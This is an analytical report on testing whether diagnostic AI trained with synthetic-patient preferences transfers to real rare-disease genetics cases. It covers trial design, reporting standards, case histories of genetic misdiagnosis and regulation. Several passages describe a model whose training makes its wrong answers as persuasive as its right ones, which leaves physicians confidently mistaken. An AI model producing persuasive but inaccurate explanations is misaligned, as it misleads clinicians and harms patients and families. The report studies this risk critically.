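The 95% interval for the total yield is about 3% to 7%. For early psychosis it is about 2% to 40%, so the high yield there is very uncertain. Excluding the seven diagnoses that others had already made leaves 11, or 2.9%. A transfer study should search outside records for an existing diagnosis before crediting a model with a discovery.

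In one of the psychosis cases, the model identified a run of poor-quality readings on chromosome 22 and suggested that a piece of the chromosome was missing, although the variant table listed no such deletion. New genome sequencing confirmed the deletion. In another case, the model linked a patient's vitiligo to a small deletion in the gene *S1PR1*. The researchers found this idea promising enough to investigate, but it still needs laboratory work, and they did not count it as a diagnosis. A scoring system based on plausibility might have given both suggestions full marks.

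The model took six to ten minutes per case, according to ABC News' *AI model helps some patients get diagnoses after years of uncertainty* (2026). Review was presumably much slower. Beggs says the model usually nominated two to six variants, possibly none of them right. If that held for all 376 cases, the reviewers had about 750 to 2,250 candidates to consider for 18 diagnoses, or roughly 40 to 125 per diagnosis. The researchers didn't measure this workload. A study of four versions would multiply it, although the versions would often suggest the same variant, which reviewers would need to assess only once.

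The reviewers could also see the model's confidence scores, which may have influenced them. On solved cases, the average score was 85.6 when the model was consistently right and 42.1 when it was wrong or the answer was unknown. That makes the scores useful for deciding what to read first, but OpenAI says they were not calibrated probabilities. A study comparing versions should hide both the score and the version from reviewers.

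This study tested a model on real patients but did not test whether feedback transfers. Clinicians helped change the system by reviewing its mistakes on solved cases, and the team added warnings to the prompt, for example about variants with too little sequencing data behind them. But those cases were real, not synthetic, and the researchers don't report running the original prompt on the 376 unsolved cases for comparison. The final workflow found the right gene and variant in both runs for 48 of 51 solved cases, but the team had used solved cases to refine it, so that figure is probably optimistic for new patients.

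### From silent running to a randomised trial

The safest way to begin testing on prospective patients is to run the models silently. Each version receives the record of every new referral as it grows, and the study stores the answers where the treating team can't see them. Months later, the researchers compare the answers with the confirmed diagnoses. Since nobody acts on the answers, they can't change which tests a patient gets, and all four versions can run on the same patients. A silent run also reveals practical failures, such as missing files or a laboratory report in a format the model can't read.

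A silent model may suggest a treatable disease that the doctors haven't considered, which raises an ethical problem. The study needs a rule for this before it starts. Perhaps an independent geneticist could see any suggestion of a disease on an agreed urgent list and alert the treating team. Patients whose team is alerted would need separate analysis, because the model has then affected their care.

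If the synthetic-preference version does well, a few clinicians could use it under supervision, to see whether they understand its answers and when they override them. A randomised trial would come next, and would be needed even if the model were accurate on real records. In an article by Narang (2026) about language models and emergency-room records, Adam Rodman, one of the researchers involved, says that a model can perform well on real clinical data and still make no difference to patients when it is deployed.

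To measure the effect of the training, the trial should compare the synthetic-preference version with the untouched or answer-trained version. A comparison with ordinary care would measure the value of having any AI system at all, which is also worth knowing. With enough money, a trial could include all three arms.

Each patient in a randomised trial gets only one version, so the trial can't use the more efficient paired test. To detect a rise from 16.7% to 20.4% in the share of patients diagnosed, it would need about 1,730 patients per arm. Clinicians might also learn from one version and apply the lesson to patients in the other arm. Randomising whole clinics avoids this but requires more patients, because patients at the same clinic tend to have similar outcomes. With 20 patients per clinic and a fairly weak correlation of 0.02 between their outcomes, the trial would need 38% more patients,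 or nearly 2,400 per arm.

A trial that large should measure more than the number of diagnoses. OpenAI recommends that future studies also measure time to a candidate, clinician effort, false positives, cost and effects on care. Another useful measure would be the number of families who receive an explanation that the clinical team later withdraws.

### Which reporting standards apply

No single reporting checklist covers the whole programme. TRIPOD-LLM, a guideline for studies that develop, tune or evaluate language models, best fits the training and the first tests. In *Reporting guidelines for studies involving generative artificial intelligence applications*, Huo, Collins and colleagues say that its developers will update it periodically and that a randomised trial must still follow CONSORT, the ordinary standard for trials.

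STARD-AI (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers the accuracy tests on retrospective and silently observed patients. It adds 18 new or modified items to the 2015 checklist for diagnostic studies. Sounderajah and colleagues encourage researchers to describe their datasets, how they evaluated the AI system, and any bias or unfairness. Reviewers of the study could use QUADAS-C, a tool for judging comparisons between diagnostic tests. According to *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging*, its questions include whether the same patients had both tests and whether the people interpreting one test knew the result of the other.

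DECIDE-AI applies when a few clinicians first use the system in live care. For the randomised trial, SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol and CONSORT-AI covers the final report. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* reports 15 AI-specific items in SPIRIT-AI and 14 in CONSORT-AI, including the algorithm version and the analysis of errors.

*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, an extension of the 2010 version of CONSORT. The *CONSORT 2025 statement* has since replaced that version, but EQUATOR Network's *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* lists no revision of CONSORT-AI. Researchers therefore currently have to combine the old AI items with the new general ones.

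Reports of generative AI trials often omit details that this study would depend on. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 reports of 73 trials. Only 23% of the reports fully described the algorithm version, and only 36.5% fully described the error analysis. None fully explained how the researchers handled poor-quality input, which in a genetics trial would include incomplete records. The median trial had 100 participants. In the paired test described above, 100 patients would give at best a one-in-six chance of detecting a gain of 3.7 points.

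Even full compliance with CONSORT-AI would not be enough, because it doesn't cover the system prompt or the settings that control how a model generates text. A transfer study should publish both for all four versions, along with the generator's code, the synthetic patients, the instructions to the geneticists and every choice they made. The real patients' records would have to stay private, but other groups could still repeat the training and test it on their own patients.

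## What can go wrong for patients if the training does not transfer

Hospitals can adopt a diagnostic system long before anyone has run a study like that. Suppose a hospital's system has learned from synthetic patients to give a single, well-argued diagnosis. For the three-year-old with seizures, it presents her uncertain variant as the cause. The explanation is convincing, so her doctors stop looking for other causes, her parents plan their next pregnancy around the variant, and her aunts and cousins ask to be tested for it.

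As of December 2026, nobody appears to have documented harm from a failed transfer. But doctors and laboratories have made the same mistakes without AI, and those cases show roughly how patients could be harmed.

### When a wrong diagnosis ends the search

After a 13-year-old boy died suddenly, his family's doctors blamed long QT syndrome, an inherited heart rhythm disorder. Based on genetic testing on his father's side, they diagnosed it in more than 20 relatives. His brother received an implanted defibrillator, which has since given him two inappropriate shocks. Mayo Clinic's *Sudden cardiac death of teen reminds physicians of promises, challenges* describes what happened when the family sought a second opinion. None of the relatives who came to Mayo had symptoms, and their heart tracings showed no sign of the syndrome at rest or during exercise. The Mayo team then sequenced the boy's exome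 and found a heart muscle disease caused by a defect in a different gene, and no one else in the family had that defect.

Over the years, Mayo Clinic has removed the diagnosis from 40% of the patients who arrived with a long QT diagnosis. The overall error rate should be lower, because people who travel for a second opinion are probably more likely than others to have a doubtful diagnosis. The American College of Cardiology's *Phenotypes of Overdiagnosed Long QT Syndrome* (2023) lists misleading genetic results among the main causes of these errors. Misdiagnosed patients can be put on lifelong medication, excluded from sport or given defibrillators they don't need.

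A false result can also harm relatives who test negative. Manrai, Funke and colleagues (2016), in *Genetic Misdiagnoses and the Potential for Health Disparities*, explain how this can happen in hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a thickening of the heart muscle. Suppose a father has the variant that causes the disease and, on another chromosome, a harmless variant that the laboratory has mistaken for the cause. Each of his children has a 50% chance of inheriting the disease variant, whatever the test for the harmless one shows. If he has four children, on average two will test negative, and one of those two will be at risk. The other two will face years of screening, which one of them doesn't need.

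### When an uncertain variant becomes the cause

Most uncertain variants that laboratories reclassify move towards benign, and firmer classifications often change too. In *The importance of variant reinterpretation in inherited cardiovascular diseases*, researchers reinterpreted 1,425 variants from 618 people evaluated for heart conditions or sudden death. The number of variants classed as "likely pathogenic" fell from 226 to 77, while the number classed as "pathogenic" rose from 63 to 81. At least 131 of the 289 variants originally in those two classes, or 45%, were therefore no longer in either.

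The change was larger still for inherited arrhythmias, according to *Improvement of variant reclassification in genetic neurodevelopmental conditions*. Of the variants classed as pathogenic or likely pathogenic in 2010, 71.2% had dropped to uncertain by 2020 under updated rules. A variant reclassified this way no longer supports the diagnosis on its own, though this doesn't prove the diagnosis was wrong.

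Today's risk may be lower than these older errors suggest. Early studies found that most healthy adults in the 1000 Genomes Project had two copies of several variants that one database listed as causing early-onset disease. *ClinVar and HGMD genomic variant classification accuracy has improved over time* reports that both databases have since become more accurate.

Patients sometimes treat an uncertain result as a firm one. *Communication about genetic testing with breast and ovarian cancer patients* describes a study of 17 patients with an uncertain variant. Although they correctly recalled that the result was uninformative, 77% interpreted it as pathogenic, and half of those had risk-reducing surgery within a year. The group was very small, but if patients make this mistake even when the result is reported as uncertain, a fluent argument that the variant is the cause would presumably make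 the mistake more common.

Reproductive decisions can be irreversible. *What is risk in clinical genetics?* describes a couple who had heard from a non-specialist that they had a high risk of another baby with a congenital malformation. The man had a vasectomy, and the genetics service later told them that the risk was low. In *Utility of prenatal trio whole-exome sequencing and methylation-specific multiplex ligation-dependent probe amplification*, a couple ended a pregnancy after testing had found a variant of uncertain significance and a scan at 34 weeks had shown brain atrophy. An ethics committee approved the decision because of the poor prognosis. An AI system that overstated the evidence for such a variant would give parents false certainty when making this kind of decision.

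### When the system misses the diagnosis

Too much caution can also harm patients. In 2007 the laboratory Athena tested a two-year-old boy with seizures and found a variant in *SCN1A*, a gene linked to a severe epilepsy called Dravet syndrome. Athena classed the variant as uncertain, then years later, after the boy had died, reclassified it as contributing to his illness. His mother alleged that Athena ignored research available at the time and that the error contributed to inappropriate treatment and his death, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Algorithms Based on Genetic Data*. A South Carolina court ruled for the laboratory, as The DNA Exchange's *What A Mess* (2020) reports.

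Other patients have had to wait for an explanation. *Variant of Uncertain Significance Patterns among Patients with Early-Onset Colorectal Cancer* covers 3,980 people. In 30 of them, an uncertain variant was later reclassified as pathogenic or likely pathogenic. For 26 of the 30, it was the first such finding in any of the 14 genes examined. Training a system to sound cautious would prevent some false diagnoses, but it could lead doctors to overlook patients like these.

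### Why the failure could go unseen

A developer who tests only on new synthetic patients will keep seeing good scores, because the failure occurs only with real ones. A hospital might not notice the failure either. Suppose 40 of the 200 patients a clinic sees each year eventually receive a diagnosis. If the training lowers Recall@1 for those 40 from 20% to 15%, the system ranks the right disease first for six of them instead of eight. The clinic is unlikely to notice a difference of two patients, especially when some diagnoses take years to confirm.

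Corrections can also fail to reach the people who need them. *Imprecision medicine* (2025) reviewed the records of 5,158 patients at two academic medical centres and found that at least 1.6% of the variant classifications in use for clinical care were out of date. In 26 instances, the testing laboratory had updated ClinVar but nobody had told the patient.

Preference training is meant to make the system produce answers that clinicians approve of. If it has taught the system to write the kind of explanation geneticists like, the system's wrong answers may read as well as its right ones. Clinicians who use the system might then miss its errors, and their good ratings would be weak evidence of accuracy.

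### Better diagnoses and more confident mistakes

Chen and colleagues studied how doctors respond to RaDaR, the diagnostic model trained on published and synthetic cases, in a randomised trial of 84 physicians from 28 hospitals. The physicians worked in paediatrics, internal medicine or neurology. Seventy-six completed the trial, 40 in the control group and 36 in the RaDaR group. Their median experience was four years.

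Each physician diagnosed five cases from their own specialty unaided, then reassessed them with either internet search alone or internet search plus RaDaR. The control group was not allowed to use any language model. The 50 cases came from the records of patients with confirmed rare diseases at Peking Union Medical College Hospital. The researchers cut off each record before the diagnosis or any definitive test appeared.

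| | Internet search alone | Internet search and RaDaR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy before assistance | 11.50% | 13.33% |
| Accuracy with assistance | 28.00% | 49.44% |
| Minutes per case | 3.69 | 3.82 |
| Helpfulness, out of 5 | 3.36 | 4.19 |
| Calibration error | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Wrong diagnoses with high confidence | 27.1% | 65.9% |

RaDaR's advantage was large, at 21.44 percentage points (95% confidence interval 11.20 to 31.68), and RaDaR took no significant extra time. The researchers found no significant evidence that the advantage depended on experience or specialty. They excluded the eight physicians who did not finish. If each group started with the planned 42, six of those eight were in the RaDaR group, but this imbalance could hardly explain such a large difference.

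The calibration error is the average distance between a physician's confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the result, which is 1 for a right diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. It is hard to interpret because it tends to rise as accuracy approaches 50%. A physician who is right with probability p, and honestly reports confidence p every time, has an expected error of

p × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × p = 2p(1 − p)

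This gives 0.40 at the control group's accuracy and 0.50 at the RaDaR group's, close to the observed 0.39 and 0.48. The higher error alone therefore doesn't show that RaDaR made physicians less well calibrated.

The RaDaR group's confidence in wrong diagnoses is more worrying. The control group made 39 confident mistakes in 200 cases (19.5%), and the RaDaR group made 60 in 180 (33.3%). Physicians with RaDaR made fewer mistakes overall but were confident in more of them. Both groups had similarly high confidence when they were right, so in the RaDaR group confidence was a poorer guide to which diagnoses needed checking. A doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may not order another test or ask a colleague.

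Chen and colleagues describe the confidence analysis as exploratory and call for safeguards against automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's suggestion too readily. The trial used prepared cases, so no patient's care depended on the answers. Every patient in those cases had a rare disease, so the trial also couldn't show how often physicians would diagnose one in a patient without one.

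The trial also does not isolate the effect of preference training, because no group used a version of RaDaR without it. Any fluent diagnostic model might have had the same effect on confidence. In addition, an automatic check, not a clinician, chose RaDaR's preferred answers.

### Who would suffer most

Between 2005 and 2007, a leading laboratory told seven patients that they had a pathogenic or presumed pathogenic variant for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. All seven were of African or unspecified ancestry, and the laboratory later reclassified both variants as benign. Manrai and colleagues found that the two original studies had comparison groups of only 85 and 100 healthy people, and that neither explicitly included people of African ancestry. One of the variants is more than 100 times as common among black Americans as among white Americans. A comparison group of 200 people that included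 20 black Americans would have had about an even chance of revealing that this variant was harmless.

Uncertain genetic test results are still more common in some groups of patients than in others. On cancer panels, people of non-European ancestry may be 1.5 to 2 times as likely to receive one, according to *Ancestry-informative markers and variants of uncertain significance on hereditary cancer panels*. In a study of cardiomyopathy testing covered in G2 Intelligence's *Racial Disparities in Access Reduce Utility of Genetic Testing*, 29% of white patients had a positive result and 24.6% an inconclusive one, compared with 18.4% and 39.8% of patients from under-represented minorities. If a simulator has the same gap, geneticists judging its synthetic patients would have little chance to correct it.

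Suppose a system wrongly presents one in ten of those inconclusive results as the cause. Per 1,000 patients, it would add about 25 false diagnoses to the 290 positive results in the white group, and about 40 to the 184 in the minority group. Even if every original positive result were correct, about 8% of the diagnoses in the white group would be false, compared with 18% in the minority group.

Uncertain results are particularly likely to lead to unnecessary surgery or screening when clinicians outside genetics misunderstand them. Duong and Solomon note that there are too few geneticists, and that delays and poor access to testing are especially serious in disadvantaged populations and poorer regions. They suggest that AI could help clinicians who have no geneticist to consult. Those clinicians have the most to gain from a system that works, but they are also the least able to tell when it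 is wrong.

### The harm of waiting

Keeping these systems out of clinics until the evidence is complete would also harm patients. Chen and colleagues put the average wait for a confirmed rare-disease diagnosis at 6.2 years. Families cannot always postpone decisions that long. Of the 115 charts reviewed in *What is risk in clinical genetics?*, 65 involved a pregnancy since the referral, and in 41 cases the patient needed urgent genetic testing so that prenatal testing could go ahead. Waits for an appointment ranged from none to 39 months.

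One patient in RaDaR's retrospective study had lived with fatty overgrowth on the left side of the body for 16 years. Exome sequencing of the blood had missed the causal variant because only some of the body's cells carried it. RaDaR suggested the right group of disorders, PIK3CA-related overgrowth spectrum, at the first visit. Doctors considered it at the fourth visit, and a tissue biopsy later supported it. Acting on RaDaR's suggestion might have led to the biopsy months earlier.

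RaDaR's average lead of 1.87 months was small, however, compared with the average of 46 months that patients waited from their first symptoms until a doctor suspected the right disease. About 40 of those months passed before they reached the specialist hospitals. A tool that general doctors used earlier could therefore save much more time, but it would have thinner records and less expert supervision.

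The harm caused by delay is a good reason to use systems that have already helped with real cases, but a weaker reason to add preference training that nobody has tested on real patients. If a version without that training performs well, a hospital can use it in the meantime.

### Controls and what each one catches

Before using a system, a hospital can test it on its own solved cases, with each record cut off before the diagnosis. If the system scores 60% on synthetic patients but 30% on 100 local cases, the drop will be obvious, because the margin of error is about plus or minus 9 points. A drop of 5 points could easily go unnoticed. Developers can then adapt the system to local records, as Nguyen and colleagues did with 50 UDN patients, provided they set aside other cases for testing. But solved cases don't show how the system handles patients whom nobody can diagnose.

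The system can avoid some wrong diagnoses by giving no answer when its confidence is below a threshold. The hospital should set that threshold using real cases, including unsolved ones, because a system trained on synthetic patients may be overconfident on real ones. Abstaining doesn't prevent mistakes the system makes with high confidence, and patients who get no answer have to keep waiting for a diagnosis.

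Mandatory variant review would catch the false diagnosis of the girl with seizures, because nobody would tell her family that the variant was the cause until a laboratory had classified it independently of the system's explanation. Mighton and colleagues list ways to gather the missing evidence, including tests of parents and other relatives, RNA analysis and enzyme measurements. They also describe grouping uncertain variants by low, middle and high suspicion, so that clinicians can concentrate on the highest group.

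Variant review can also miss errors. Reviewers assess the variants they are given, so they may never see the one the system missed. They can also rely on the same faulty evidence as the system. The laboratory that Manrai and colleagues studied had its own experts, and in 2016 an expert-curated database still listed four of five common, harmless variants as disease-causing.

Once the system is in use, the hospital can monitor overrides for recurring disagreements, which may mean that a preference has not carried over. The overall override rate is harder to interpret because clinicians often reject the output of some software. Singh and colleagues cite a review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts. The hospital would learn more if clinicians recorded their own diagnosis before seeing the system's, as they did in the RaDaR trial. Once the right answers are known, it can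 count how often clinicians gave up a correct diagnosis after seeing the system's.

Finally, the hospital should decide in advance which problems would make it withdraw the system or return to an earlier version. Either step protects only future patients, so the hospital also needs a record of which version contributed to each diagnosis. It can then review the affected cases and contact the families.

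Families can be contacted again without losing trust. In *Not Forgotten*, Gupta, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 adults whose variants a laboratory had reclassified. Most still considered testing worthwhile, and many saw the new result as a sign of continuing care, although they wanted better communication. A family that had made an irreversible decision because of a false diagnosis might well feel differently.

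### Rules in the United States and the European Union

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration regulates diagnostic software as a medical device unless it qualifies for an exemption under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software must use medical information to support a health professional's decisions, and must not analyse medical images or signals from laboratory instruments. The professional must also be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying primarily on the software. A program that suggests diseases from a doctor's notes might qualify, but one that processes raw sequencing signals would not. The exemption relies on professionals being able to judge a recommendation by reviewing the reasons for it, which is harder if training has made the explanations more persuasive but no more accurate.

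The EU's Medical Device Regulation generally puts software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could cause. Software for genetic testing may instead fall under the regulation for in vitro diagnostics, usually in class C, the second-highest of four risk classes. In both cases, an outside body normally has to assess the software.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI in such devices, although these do not yet apply as of December 2026. One is that training data must be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. A developer who trained a system on synthetic patients would need to show that the synthetic data met this standard.
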